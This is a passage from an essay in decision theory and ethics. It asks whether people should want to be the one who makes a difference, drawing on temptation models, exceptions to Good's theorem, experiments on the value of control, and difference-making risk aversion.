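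The rule that more options are never worse also has exceptions. The best known is temptation. In an example from Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, someone who will crave a hamburger at lunchtime would rather go to a vegetarian restaurant than to one that serves both hamburgers and vegetarian meals. She may resist the hamburger if it is on the menu, but resisting has a cost. Gul and Pesendorfer value a set as:

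U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Here u measures how good an option is when nothing else tempts the chooser, v measures how tempting it is, and each maximum runs over the options in A. Suppose the vegetarian meal has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. A restaurant that serves only the vegetarian meal is worth 10, and one that serves only the hamburger is worth 4. A restaurant with both is worth 10 − 3 = 7, because she orders the vegetarian meal but loses 3 by resisting the hamburger. If the hamburger's v rises to 8, she orders it, and the restaurant with both is worth 4.

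To apply the formula to the delivery, suppose staying at home on a cold night has a temptation value of 20 and driving has none. You still drive in the decisive situation, but it is now worth 95 − 20 = 75. In the guaranteed situation, staying at home is both the most tempting option and the best one, so you have nothing to resist and the situation is still worth 100. Temptation widens the gap from 5 to 25.

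Gul and Pesendorfer treat the agent as having the same preferences from morning to lunchtime, not as a series of selves with different goals. She is therefore unambiguously better off without the temptation. Their key assumption, "Set Betweenness", is that if A is at least as good as B, the combined set is no better than A and no worse than B. They concede that this excludes some possibilities, such as temptations adding up so that the combined set is worse than either part, or a long menu being tiring to deal with. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that the assumption rules out plausible and interesting forms of temptation, and propose weaker conditions.

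The rule that an extra option never makes a situation worse has other exceptions. A nurse who sometimes picks up the wrong one of two similar ampoules would do better with only the right one in the cupboard. When Professor Procrastinate agrees to review her student's paper, she gains the option of reviewing it, but she puts it off and the student ends up worse off. An option can also do harm even if nobody uses it, since being the only person who can open a safe may attract robbers. In all these cases, either the agent doesn't choose perfectly or the option changes more than the list of choices. An agent who wants to be decisive should ask whether either applies to her.

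### Free information

Good's theorem, that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off on average, looks much like the rule about options. Earlier versions exist: according to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Frank Ramsey anticipated the theorem in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson published a forerunner of it in 1931. If E₁, E₂ and so on are the possible answers to a question, Good's inequality is:

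Σ P(Eₖ) × max EU(a | Eₖ) ≥ max Σ P(Eₖ) × EU(a | Eₖ)

Each maximum runs over the available acts a, and EU(a | Eₖ) is the expected utility of act a given the answer Eₖ. On the left, the agent learns the answer before picking the best act, while on the right she must pick a single act without learning it. The left side can't be smaller, because she could always pick the same act whatever she learned.

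Good's theorem implies that free information can't make an agent worse off, but information that wouldn't change her decision has no value to her. By analogy, free control over an outcome can't make her worse off, since she can always use it to leave things as they were. But control has no value to her if she already has the outcome she would choose, as she does in the guaranteed situation.

Even the claim that free information never hurts has exceptions. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* describes a clock with one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. At a glance, you can tell the position only to within one step. For 60 cents, you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is an odd number, or one that pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, you think each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so you buy neither. Suppose the hand is at 53. After a glance, you know that it is at 52,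 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so you buy the "even" bet and lose. Wherever the hand is, looking leads you to buy the losing bet, so you would be better off not looking. Good's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the things you might learn never overlap.

Ahmed and Salow's other exception comes from the Allais paradox. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. Many people prefer a ticket that pays $5 million on numbers 2 to 11 to one that pays $1 million on numbers 1 to 11. But if both tickets also pay $1 million on every number from 12 to 100, they prefer the second ticket, which now pays $1 million for certain. Suppose you have these preferences and can ask whether the number is above 11. If it is, the tickets in each pair pay the same. If it isn't, both pairs offer the same choice, so in at least one of them you will switch to the ticket you now reject. Asking can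 have no other effect on that decision. Standard expected utility theory counts these preferences as irrational, but some of its rivals allow them.

Knowledge can also spoil the thing you want. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an example, adapted from earlier work, of a crime novel that you would enjoy unless you first read a summary naming the villain. Control has a similar exception. If you want a friend to apologise because he is sorry, you don't want the power to make him do it.

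In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would choose if you had no evidence about them, and has put $1 in that box. If you choose now, you can expect to get $1. If you first read a note that names the box with the money and is 90% likely to be right, you will follow it, and your expected payoff falls to 90 cents. Without the note, your choice was sure to match the location of the money, although it didn't cause the money to be there. Evidential decision theory has an exception of its own in Newcomb's problem. If you can look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this into account, looking is strong evidence that the box is empty, so the theory tells you not to look.

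Ahmed and Salow think a simpler principle survives their counterexamples, which is that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. Suppose you can bet on heads or tails. If you can make the bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow, you have four options instead of two: heads either way, tails either way, heads if it rains and tails if it doesn't, or the reverse. You don't need to find out whether it rains, since a computer could place the bet for you. The four options include both original bets, so the best of the four is at least as good, by your own lights, as the better of the original two.

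This principle is about choosing your act according to the situation, whereas the argument is about wanting the situation to depend on your act. You can easily do the first without having reason to want the second. For example, someone who stays at home whenever the nurse is coming makes her act depend on the situation in the best way, but she does best when the nurse comes and nothing depends on her.

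### Who brings it about

The ties between guaranteed and decisive situations rest on the assumption that a dose from the nurse is worth as much as a dose from you. If V(w, i) is the value of a result w that person i brings about, agent-neutrality is the principle that:

V(w, i) = V(w, j) for any two people i and j

Who acts can still matter under this principle. If Abdullah is the better rescuer, he should be the one to jump into the pond, but only because that is better for the child.

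Greaves and colleagues draw on the philosopher Liam Murphy to explain why agent-neutrality suits benevolence. A rule against killing forbids me to kill one innocent person even to stop others from killing several, because my aim under that rule is that *I* not kill. Under a principle of beneficence, however, I should not help someone if doing so would prevent others from giving greater help. Everyone who follows this principle has the same aim, that people benefit as much as possible.

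A preference for making a difference yourself is relative to you even if everyone agrees about what is good. Suppose you and the nurse both want the patient to be treated. You will agree that the best arrangement is the one most likely to get her the medicine at the least cost. But if each of you wants to be the only person the delivery depends on, at most one of you can get what you want.

Greaves and colleagues accept that agent-neutrality has limits. They allow that benevolence may give extra weight to your own family and friends, and they leave room for moral considerations other than benevolence. If you promised to deliver the medicine yourself, for example, the nurse can't keep that promise for you by treating the patient. You would then have a reason to want to make the delivery, though it would come from the promise rather than the patient's need.

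You could also value human effort without caring whose it is, and think it better for somebody to save the patient than for her to recover by luck. This view is agent-neutral. It might favour a world in which people's choices matter, but it gives you no reason to prefer your own delivery to the nurse's.

### How finely to describe outcomes

Anyone who rejects agent-neutrality can include her own role in the description of the outcome, as in the repaired version of the argument. Decision theorists often do this. Schwarz lists several apparent counterexamples to expected utility theory, including the Allais paradox, Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who prefers the second-largest slice of cake, and Mark Machina's example of a mother who wants to be fair when she gives one of her children a treat. All of them disappear if the outcomes are described in enough detail. For example, the guest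 is choosing a modest slice over a greedy one rather than less cake over more.

Such descriptions are often reasonable, since people do care about manners and fairness, but they can also be used to excuse almost anything. The cautious agent prefers plan A to B, B to C and C to A. If "plan A when B was available" and "plan A when C was available" are different outcomes, and B and C are divided the same way, no outcome appears in more than one of her comparisons, so her preferences no longer form a cycle. She would still pay for a series of trades that left her with her original plan, but she could say that each trade bought her something new. Dominance weakens in the same way. Any bonus for saving the patient yourself makes the decisive situation better than the guaranteed one when you drive, so the guaranteed situation no longer dominates. By adding a suitable bonus to each situation, you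 could justify any ranking of the three.

Fine-grained descriptions of outcomes also cause a technical problem. In the standard theory that Ahmed and Salow set out, the possible acts include every way of assigning outcomes to possible worlds. If "you saved the patient" is an outcome, one of these acts produces it in a world where you stayed at home and the nurse made the delivery. Nobody could perform that act, yet the theory requires you to have preferences about it.

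Schwarz gives an extreme example of a desire about one's own choice, in which someone's only basic desire is *not* to maximise expected utility, and she knows this about herself. Arguably, all her options then have the same expected utility in every decision, so she maximises it whatever she does and can never get what she wants. Wanting to be decisive is also a desire about how one's choice relates to everything else. It isn't self-defeating in this way, but its consequences are worth checking.

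One check is to keep the bonus the same in every case. Suppose saving the patient yourself is worth an extra 20. The decisive situation is then worth 115 and the guaranteed one 100, so you should be willing to give up as much as 15 units of value to stop the nurse from setting out. Most people who want to make a difference would be appalled by this. They could reasonably reply that the bonus doesn't count if you created the need yourself. But then they value answering a need that already exists, not simply being the one who saves the patient, and that gives them no reason to wish for the need.

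## Reasons to want to be the one who brings it about

The repaired argument for wanting to be decisive still needs a reason to set b, the bonus for saving the patient yourself, above zero.

### Wanting the credit

Jacinta, who jumps into the pond ahead of a better rescuer, acts as if b were large. Greaves and colleagues stress that she is keen to do good, and that the saved life will count as part of her causal impact only if she makes the rescue. They still think her preference is not benevolent, and also morally inappropriate, because the drowning child's safety should be the main concern.

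Wanting credit is different from wanting to be decisive. Voters in a landslide election can share credit for the result even though no single vote decided it. Similarly, suppose Abdullah is certain to save a drowning child if Jacinta doesn't, and Jacinta would also succeed, but more slowly. The child will be saved either way, yet Jacinta gets all the causal credit if she jumps in first. A passer-by whose phone call brings a lifeguard to an empty beach is decisive, but people will mostly thank the lifeguard.

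### The impact philanthropist

Duncan (2004) describes an "impact philanthropist", who wants to make a difference. Greaves and colleagues contrast this donor with a "public goods" philanthropist, who wants good outcomes, and a "warm glow" philanthropist, who wants to give.

The three can differ. Suppose 100 children in a district need a vaccine, and you give $1,000 to a clinic that provides it. The first $1,000 the clinic receives pays for 60 children in the nearest villages, the second for 30 who live further away, and the third for the 10 who are hardest to reach.

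| Gifts from other donors | Children vaccinated | Extra children vaccinated because you gave |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| $1,000 | 90 | 30 |
| $2,000 | 100 | 10 |

A public goods philanthropist hopes for the bottom row, while an impact philanthropist hopes for the top one. A warm glow philanthropist feels the same in all three cases, since she gives $1,000 each time. When other people's $2,000 gets the vaccine to forty more children, the number of children the impact philanthropist herself reaches falls by fifty.

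Like Jon's hope for a severe landslide, the impact philanthropist's preference doesn't have to lead her to do harm. If she discouraged another donor, any children who missed out as a result would count against her own impact. She will still be disappointed to learn that others have given.

Individual impacts also don't add up to the total. If you and another donor each give $1,000, each of you can truthfully say that 30 fewer children would have been vaccinated without your gift. Those impacts add up to 60, but the clinic has vaccinated 90 children. Each member of a group of impact philanthropists could therefore measure their own impact accurately and still have a poor idea of what the group had achieved.

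### Meaning

Many people still want to make the difference themselves after seeing that this can conflict with benevolence. Greaves and colleagues suspect that this is because people want their lives to be meaningful. Jacinta will be glad that the child is safe whoever does the rescuing, but she may find her day more satisfying and her life more meaningful if she does it. A donor whose gift to a malaria charity keeps hundreds of children alive has done something significant with her life, while one who pays to prevent a catastrophe that was never going to happen may feel that her sacrifice was for nothing.

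Greaves and colleagues reply that this motive is unstable in someone who is trying to be benevolent. Such a person expects her life to gain meaning from helping others. Once she accepts that her preference works against helping them, she can't coherently expect it to make her life more meaningful than real benevolence would. They call the result a "semi-egoistic halfway house" and mention that Jon Elster has made a similar objection to warm glow giving.

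This reply works only against people who claim to be benevolent. Someone could coherently treat the significance of her own life as a separate good, much as a mountaineer wants to climb to the summit rather than take a helicopter. Unlike the mountaineer, though, a would-be rescuer needs someone to be in trouble. She may reasonably look for places where people already need help, but it is much harder to see why her wish for a meaningful life should count for much against a patient's interest in having a second source of medicine.

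The appeal to meaning is more persuasive when it concerns a whole community. Suppose humanity spent a century building a defence against an asteroid that was never going to hit the Earth. That would seem a tragic waste of goodwill and cooperation as well as money, and the regret wouldn't be about any one person's part in it. But much of the regret is surely about what else people could have done with the effort. If it had no other use, people would be relieved to learn that there had been no danger, and hardly anyone would wish the asteroid had been on course to give the work a point.

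### Integrity

In a 1973 critique of utilitarianism, Bernard Williams described a man named Jim who arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to release nineteen of them if Jim will shoot one himself. According to Greaves and colleagues, most authors think Jim should accept, but non-consequentialists, who believe that results are not all that matters morally, generally hold that he also has very strong reasons to refuse. Williams connected such reasons with integrity and with the idea that a person has a special responsibility for what he does himself, as opposed to what others do.

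If it matters so much who does the killing, perhaps it also matters who does the saving. Greaves and colleagues grant that direct causal impact may matter morally in this way. But they see less room to defend the desire to make a difference on these grounds, because people who have it usually intend it as an expression of benevolence, whereas Jim's reluctance to shoot openly conflicts with benevolence.

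Jim's case also counts against wanting to be decisive. Nineteen lives depend on him, and this is so terrible because of his integrity. If the captain changed his mind and let everyone go, Jim would be overjoyed, even though he would lose his chance to make a difference.

Williams's other thoughts about integrity offer the defender more support. He argued that people build their lives around certain commitments, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to set these aside whenever doing so would produce better results overall. A doctor who has fought a disease in one valley for twenty years might appeal to this argument if she wants to be the one who ends it. Yet her commitment was presumably to ending the disease. If someone else's vaccine ends it first, her aim has been achieved, though she may miss the work.

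Other commitments include a role for the agent. A novelist wants to write her book, and parents want to bring up their own children. In these cases b can be large and reasonable. But nobody else can give the novelist what she wants, so she has no guaranteed situation to compare with the decisive one. There can be such a situation when a patient needs medicine and either of two people can provide it.

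### Being an actual cause

Common moral judgements seem to give weight to what a person actually brings about. Many people think killing is worse than letting die. They also judge a drunk driver who hits a child more harshly than one who was equally reckless but met nobody on the road, a case made famous by Thomas Nagel's work on moral luck. Likewise, if two lifeguards make equally brave dives and only one reaches a swimmer in time, people will thank that one more. A defender could conclude that part of the moral worth of a life lies in the good it actually causes, and that it makes sense to want some of that worth for oneself.

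These judgements are controversial, since the two drivers made the same choice and took the same risk. Even if they are correct, they are about how much praise or blame people deserve, given what happened. Suppose the second lifeguard dives in and finds the swimmer has already reached the shore. She has missed a chance to earn gratitude, but this is no reason to wish the swimmer had stayed in the water.

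Jacinta's case is also a problem for the view that it is always valuable to be the cause of something good. One could amend the view so that an agent gets credit only if she doesn't make the good outcome less likely. Jacinta would then get no credit if the child would be safer with Abdullah. If the two swim equally well, whoever jumps in gets the credit, and each may hope to be the one. That hope is harmless, but it gives a bystander no reason to prefer either rescuer.

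A stricter amendment would give credit only to people who make the good outcome more likely. Jacinta would then get none if Abdullah would certainly have saved the child. But if the credit grows with the increase in probability, she gets more credit the worse the child's chances would have been without her. This gives her a reason to hope that no one else is on the beach, just as Jon had a reason to hope for a severe landslide.

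### Change for the better

Another defence avoids the charge of egoism by placing the value in the world rather than in the agent. Suppose two people have the same total happiness over their lives, but one starts out miserable and becomes steadily happier, while the other starts out happy and ends in misery. Many people think the first life is better. If they are right, improvement may be good in itself, and even a purely benevolent person should care about making things better as well as about how good they are.

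However, improving something over time differs from making a difference to it. The patient goes from ill to well whether you or the nurse brings the medicine, so her recovery is just as great an improvement in the guaranteed situation. An agent can also make a large difference without improving anything. An engineer who stops a dam from bursting leaves the town below as it was the day before. So the value of improvement is a reason to hope that the patient recovers, but it doesn't favour one way of getting her the medicine over another.

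### What people pay for control

None of these defences shows that everyone ought to have a positive b. But many people may have one anyway, and economists have tried to measure it by asking how much money people will give up to keep control of a decision.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes an experiment designed to separate the value of control itself from the value of the better results it can bring. The experiment paired a principal with an agent. Each chose a project and an effort level from 0 to 100, which was the percentage chance that the project would succeed. The principal started with the right to decide and named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand that right over. The experimenters then carried out the choices of whoever held the right, and that person paid for the effort.

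In one of the ten games, a failed project paid the principal 100 points. A successful one paid her 220 if it was the project she preferred and 190 if it was the agent's. If she kept control, her best effort level was 60, which cost 36 points:

Keeping control: 0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136

Delegating to an agent who chooses 40: 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136

A principal who cared only about her average earnings should therefore have delegated to any agent who chose at least 40. Suppose she instead required at least 65. Delegating to an agent who chose 65 would earn her 158.5 points on average, about 17% more than keeping control, so she would be giving up as much as 22.5 points to keep it.

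Real participants might have disliked risk or cared about what the agent earned. In the second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues therefore turned each principal's own choices into pairs of lotteries, without telling her where they came from. One lottery had the payoffs and probabilities she had faced when she kept control, and the other had those of the worst delegation she would have accepted. She stated the smallest sure payment she would take in place of each. If only the payoffs mattered to her, the two answers should have matched. The principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more on average, so they had been giving up that much to stay in control.

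In a paper with the same main title, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment in Cologne with 60 individual principals and found a premium of 17.0%. They also tested 30 teams of two, whose average premium was 17.6%. The premium was only 8.6% in the 21 teams where both members were content with how they had reached decisions, but 38.7% in the nine where at least one member had felt excluded or had given up. In the version they published in 2023, Buffat and colleagues describe this analysis of the teams as exploratory, and nine teams is a small sample.

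Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, ran the experiment in France and Japan and analysed the choices of 274 principals. The average premium was between 13% and 25%, depending on the country and the type of agent. They wanted to know whether people pay to be free of someone else's decisions, to have power over someone else, or to carry out their own decision. The premium remained even when they replaced the agent with a computer program, which left no other person to escape or control. They concluded that the wish to carry out one's own decision was the only significant motive in either country.

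In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) asked 108 participants at the University of Delaware to bet on themselves or on someone else. In the main version, each participant looked briefly at questions from two quizzes, one she would take and one a partner would take, and estimated the chance that each question would get a correct answer. She then chose ten times between a bet that paid $20 if she got a particular question right and a bet that paid $20 if her partner got a different one right.

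Participants with accurate beliefs who wanted only to maximise their earnings would have bet on themselves half the time. With the overconfident estimates participants actually gave, they would have done so 56.3% of the time. The actual participants bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, so overconfidence explains most of the excess. When the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves in 65.8% of choices, against a predicted 53.8%. The published version, *The Control Premium* (2014), reports a larger overall gap, of 64.9% against 56.4%. In both versions, the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

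In the most direct test, *Choosing (not) to choose* (June 2026), Freundt, Herz and Kopp studied 1,422 people recruited online. They first used a series of choices to find two lotteries that each participant liked equally. They then measured how much she would pay to choose between those two herself rather than let another person choose for her. Because she liked the lotteries equally, choosing could bring her no better result. On average, participants would pay 5.0% of the expected value at stake, but they differed widely: 53.8% would pay to choose, 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose.

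Freundt and colleagues also found that the average premium fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss. This suggests that people partly dislike having another person decide for them, which is hard to reconcile with what Ferreira and colleagues found using a computer. But the experiments differ in many ways. In one, the winner of the decision right also had to choose and pay for a level of effort, while in the other participants only picked a lottery.

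### From what people want to what is rational

In the medicine delivery, the patient's treatment has a value of 100 and the drive has a value of −5. If these premiums carried over to that case, a 5% premium would make b equal to 5, so you would be indifferent between the decisive situation and the guaranteed one. A 17% premium would make the decisive situation better by 12. The estimates are therefore large enough to matter if people feel about a stranger's medicine as they do about their own winnings in a laboratory, which none of these experiments tested.

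The results do count against dismissing a desire for control as confusion, because a confused person would pay for control erratically. In the main versions of their experiment, Owens and colleagues found that 69 of 84 participants behaved as if they had a fixed price, betting on themselves whenever the expected cost was below it and on their partner whenever it was above. Paying a steady price for something one wants is consistent with expected utility theory. Owens and colleagues add that money lost through overconfidence clearly leaves people worse off, but money spent on control may not, if control is what they wanted.

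However, consistency doesn't show that a preference is well founded. If the people who pay to choose were evidence that being in control is better, the 27.1% who pay to avoid choosing would be evidence that it is worse. Each group can be rational given its own preferences. People may also pay to choose out of habit, even when they have nothing to gain from it. Outside the laboratory, people who decide for you often know less about what you want or have aims of their own, so keeping control usually leads to better results.

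The experiments also can't show that the original argument is right, because that argument assumed only a desire for the good outcome. Researchers obtained these figures by removing or subtracting whatever control added to the expected results, so the figures measure a separate desire for control itself. An agent who lacks that desire isn't making a mistake.

It also matters who bears the loss. The participants mostly gave up their own expected earnings, whereas the child in the pond suffers for Jacinta's preference. Buffat and colleagues make a similar point about companies, whose shareholders care about results and lose money when a manager keeps a decision that someone else would handle better. A driver who gives up 17 units of her own comfort to make the delivery herself makes a large sacrifice, but she is entitled to make it. If she sends away a nurse who was certain to arrive, and has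 a 17% chance of failing to get through herself, she imposes that risk on the patient.

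## Risk aversion about the difference one makes

In most of the cases so far, a desire to make a difference affects what people hope for more than what they do. Jon hopes for a severe landslide, but he helps whether or not it is severe. When outcomes are uncertain, the same desire can lead a cautious person to choose a different act.

In the medicine delivery, your drive had a 20% chance of doing 95 units of good and an 80% chance of wasting 5, for an average gain of 15. Now suppose you could spend the evening helping a neighbour instead, which would certainly do 12 units of good. Someone who cares only about the average result should drive, but many people would help the neighbour because the drive will probably achieve nothing.

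Greaves and colleagues call this attitude difference-making risk aversion. People are risk averse about a quantity if they prefer a certain amount of it to a gamble with the same average. Here the quantity is how much better things go than if the agent had done nothing. A standard model has her choose the act A that maximises:

E[u(V(A) − V(D))]

V(A) is the value of the outcome if she does A, V(D) is its value if she does nothing, and E is the expected value. The function u is increasing and concave, so its slope never gets steeper as the difference grows. For example, someone who minds doing harm twice as much as she values doing good has u(d) = d for gains and u(d) = 2d for losses. For her, the drive scores 0.2 × 95 − 0.8 × 10 = 11 and helping the neighbour scores 12.

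If u is a straight line, the formula ranks acts by how good their outcomes are on average. The trouble comes from combining a curved u with a concern for the difference one makes.

### Two kinds of caution

In an example from Greaves and colleagues, Mustafa has $1,000 to give to a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria, one that treats children for parasitic worms, or both. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Suppose these chances are independent, and $1,000 does 12 units of good if the bed nets work and 10 if the deworming does. Giving everything to the bed nets does 6 units of good on average, while splitting the money equally does 5.5. But splitting cuts the chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 25%. If u is the square root, the expected value of u is 0.5 × √12, or about 1.73, for the bed nets and about 2.00 for splitting, so Mustafa splits his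 gift.

He would have no such reason if he were risk averse about how well the world goes overall. Suppose the world contains 10,000 units of good without his gift, and he values the total by its square root. The square root curve is almost straight between 10,000 and 10,012, so he gives everything to the bed nets. Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences*, argues that risk aversion is unjustified when preferences are altruistic, and that someone making a single donation should therefore choose one charity.

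Evie, another donor in the paper, is choosing between global health and preventing human extinction. She accepts that preventing extinction does more good on average, but her $1,000 might have only one chance in a trillion trillion of making the difference. Risk aversion about the difference she makes favours global health, while risk aversion about how the world turns out could favour preventing extinction, because extinction would be one of the worst possible outcomes. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* separates these two attitudes and calls the second one "avoiding the worst".

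The two attitudes can also conflict in small cases. Suppose a coin toss will determine whether a village has 10 units of food or none. You can promise to send 10 units if it has none, or deliver 4 units now. The promise guarantees the village 10 units. The delivery leaves it with 14 or 4 units, an average of 9, so the promise is safer for the village and better on average. But the promise gives you a 50% chance of contributing nothing. With a square-root u, the promise scores 0.5 × √10, or about 1.58, while the delivery scores 2.

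People make a similar mistake with money. In *Valuing bets and hedges*, Frederick, Levis and colleagues (2018) found that many people won't pay the expected value of a risky asset or of its perfect hedge, an asset that would cancel the risk. Disliking risk could explain the first refusal, but it should make the hedge more attractive.

### Swap and sweeten

Greaves and colleagues use a case called "Swap and sweeten" to argue that difference-making risk aversion is incompatible with pure benevolence. A fair coin determines how good the outcome is:

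| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x |

If x is positive, B stochastically dominates A. This means that for every level of value v:

P(B reaches at least v) ≥ P(A reaches at least v)

and that B has a strictly higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose x is 1. Both options are certain to reach 10 and have a 50% chance of reaching 20, but only B can reach 21.

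The difference-maker instead applies u to the amount each option adds. A adds 10 however the coin lands, while B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails. If u is the square root function, A scores √10, or about 3.16, and B scores 0.5 × √(20 + x), so she chooses A whenever x is below 20. If x is 19, she turns down an option that adds 19.5 on average for one that adds 10.

A footnote in the 2022 working paper gives the limit as 2.5 instead of 20. That is wrong for this table but right for a version in a talk about the work of Greaves and colleagues, where B yields 10 + x on heads and 20 + x on tails. The footnote probably belongs to that version.

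The limit depends on how sharply u curves. It is about 1.6 if u(d) is d to the power 0.9, and 100 if u(d) is the natural logarithm of 1 + d. But the problem arises for anyone who is risk averse about gains. When x is zero, both options add 10 on average and B's contribution is more spread out, so she strictly prefers A. If her preferences change smoothly as x grows, she still prefers A when x is positive but small enough.

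Greaves and colleagues argue that B is better than A by comparing both with an option C, which gives 10 on heads and 20 on tails. B is as good as C on heads and better on tails, so B is better than C. A and C each give a 50% chance of 10 and a 50% chance of 20, so they are equally good.

A difference-maker could deny that A and C are equally good, on the grounds that she cares about what happens in each state and A is better than C on heads. She never chooses an option that is worse in every state, so she respects statewise dominance. Her position is consistent, but it is hard to describe as concern for the people affected. Suppose the numbers are years of life for a patient, and her doctor must choose between treatments A and B. If x is 1, the patient should ask for B, because either treatment gives her a 50% chance of only ten years, and otherwise she gets 21 years with B and 20 with A.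 The patient has no reason to care that a doctor who chooses A can be sure of having added ten years to her life.

### Rio and Renzo

Difference-making risk aversion can also make a group do worse. In another case from Greaves and colleagues, Rio and Renzo each choose between two projects. Safe saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing x lives. Risky saves either no lives or four, with equal probability. If both choose Risky, exactly one of them will save four lives. These are the totals when x is 0.5:

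| | Rio chooses Safe | Rio chooses Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Renzo chooses Safe | 3 | 1.5 or 5.5 |
| Renzo chooses Risky | 1.5 or 5.5 | 4 |

With a square-root u, Safe scores √1.5, or about 1.22, and Risky scores 0.5 × √4 = 1. Each agent chooses Safe whatever the other does, and the total is 3. If both had chosen Risky, the total would certainly have been 4. If the agents had taken the square root of the total instead, each would have chosen Risky whatever the other did.

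Benevolent people can also get bad results together for more ordinary reasons. Greaves and colleagues describe Douglas and Gustav, who want to have lunch together but go to different restaurants because each is wrong about where the other will go. Malin and Jill meet for pizza although both prefer curry, because each correctly expects the other to choose pizza. A phone call would solve either problem. Thomas and Lél disagree about what will happen if one of them eats alone, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma even though they agree about which outcomes are good.

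Rio and Renzo have no false beliefs and don't disagree about the facts. Talking to each other wouldn't help them, and neither would a binding contract, though one could help the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Before the results are in, each prefers the arrangement in which both choose Safe, because it guarantees a contribution of 1.5. They would want the better arrangement only if they cared less about their own contributions.

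Greaves and colleagues make the contrast precise using Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices in which nobody would prefer to change only their own. "Strong collective defeat" occurs if people agree on the probabilities but every equilibrium is statewise dominated by some other combination. This can't happen to expected utility maximisers who share a utility function that increases with goodness. The combination with the highest expected utility is an equilibrium, because nobody can improve on it by changing their own choice. No other combination can dominate it, because that combination would have a higher expected utility.

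However, strong collective defeat can happen to people who care only about the total but differ in how much they dislike risk. In the paper's example, Hong is risk averse and Liu is not. The table uses one life for each of the small amounts that the paper leaves open, and gives the lives saved on heads and on tails:

| | Liu does A | Liu does B |
|---|---|---|
| Hong does A | 50 or 150 | 1 or 201 |
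| Hong does B | 98 for certain | 49 or 149 |

Liu maximises the average and does B whatever Hong does. If Hong takes the square root of the total, she also does B whatever Liu does. They end up with 49 or 149, when they could have had 50 or 150.

This weakens the claim that strong collective defeat reveals a lack of benevolence. Greaves and colleagues suggest two replies. First, benevolence may require a particular attitude to risk, in which case Hong or Liu falls short of it. Second, Hong and Liu have failed to coordinate their attitudes, much as Thomas and Lél have failed to coordinate their beliefs. Rio and Renzo, by contrast, have identical attitudes and still do badly. The second reply seems stronger, since it doesn't require choosing one correct degree of caution.

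Rio and Renzo could avoid the problem by being cautious about the difference they make together. But then it is unclear why the group should include only the two of them. If it includes everyone whose actions affect the result, they are close to caring about how well things go overall.

One could also object that neither Rio nor Renzo can make both of them choose differently. The talk acknowledges this and offers Swap and sweeten, an argument that needs only one agent. The objection also rests on the assumption that each should treat the other's choice as fixed. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that evidential decision theory implies risk neutrality in moral decisions, given plausible empirical assumptions.

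A similar problem arises for people who dislike unknown probabilities. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Bussaba bets on black and Rochana on red, and each chooses an urn. A winning bet saves 10 lives with the first urn and does as much good as saving 10.5 lives with the second. If both choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so they should both choose the second. Yet if each wants to know the chance that *her own* bet will save lives, both may choose the first.

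### What counts as doing nothing

Greaves and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, is sympathetic to something like difference-making risk aversion but objects to singling out one option as the baseline. Consequentialists judge options by their results and usually deny that the distinction between acts and omissions matters in itself, so they seem to have no reason to measure every option against inaction. A non-consequentialist who thinks that doing harm is worse than allowing it may find this baseline more natural.

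The choice of baseline can also favour inaction heavily. St Jules imagines an act that changes the weather in unpredictable ways, as almost any act might:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (tornado) | 1 (no tornado) |
| Act | 1 (no tornado) | 0 (tornado) |

The chance of a tornado is 50% whether or not the agent acts. But compared with doing nothing, acting prevents a tornado in one state and causes one in the other. If losses count double, acting scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, and doing nothing scores zero. The act would be worth doing only if it was also certain to do some good, worth more than a third as much as preventing a tornado. An agent who took such side effects seriously might hardly ever act.

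St Jules's third objection is that the attitude discourages people from changing plans. Suppose a foundation is about to fund a project that is equally likely to save 100 lives or cause 60 deaths. You could persuade it to fund one that will certainly save 40, which is twice the first project's average. Suppose also that you count losses double. If the money were yours, you would choose the second project. But if you measure your difference against the foundation's current plan, persuading it to switch gains 100 lives if the first project would have failed and loses 60 if it would have succeeded. That scores 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 120 = −10, so you would say nothing. The same reasoning would stop you from cancelling your own standing donation to the first project, if you treated letting it continue as doing nothing.

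### Repairs and their costs

St Jules proposes several ways to keep some concern for one's own difference while avoiding these problems. One is to measure each comparison in both directions and subtract:

E[u(V(A) − V(D))] − E[u(V(D) − V(A))]

In the tornado case, both terms are −0.5, so acting and doing nothing tie. But this repair can remove the caution it was meant to preserve. If losses count double, the new score is three times the average difference, so the agent becomes risk neutral. If u(d) = 1 − e^(−d), another standard concave function, she becomes risk seeking about gains. A certain gain of 1 scores about 2.35, while a 50% chance of a gain of 2 scores about 3.63.

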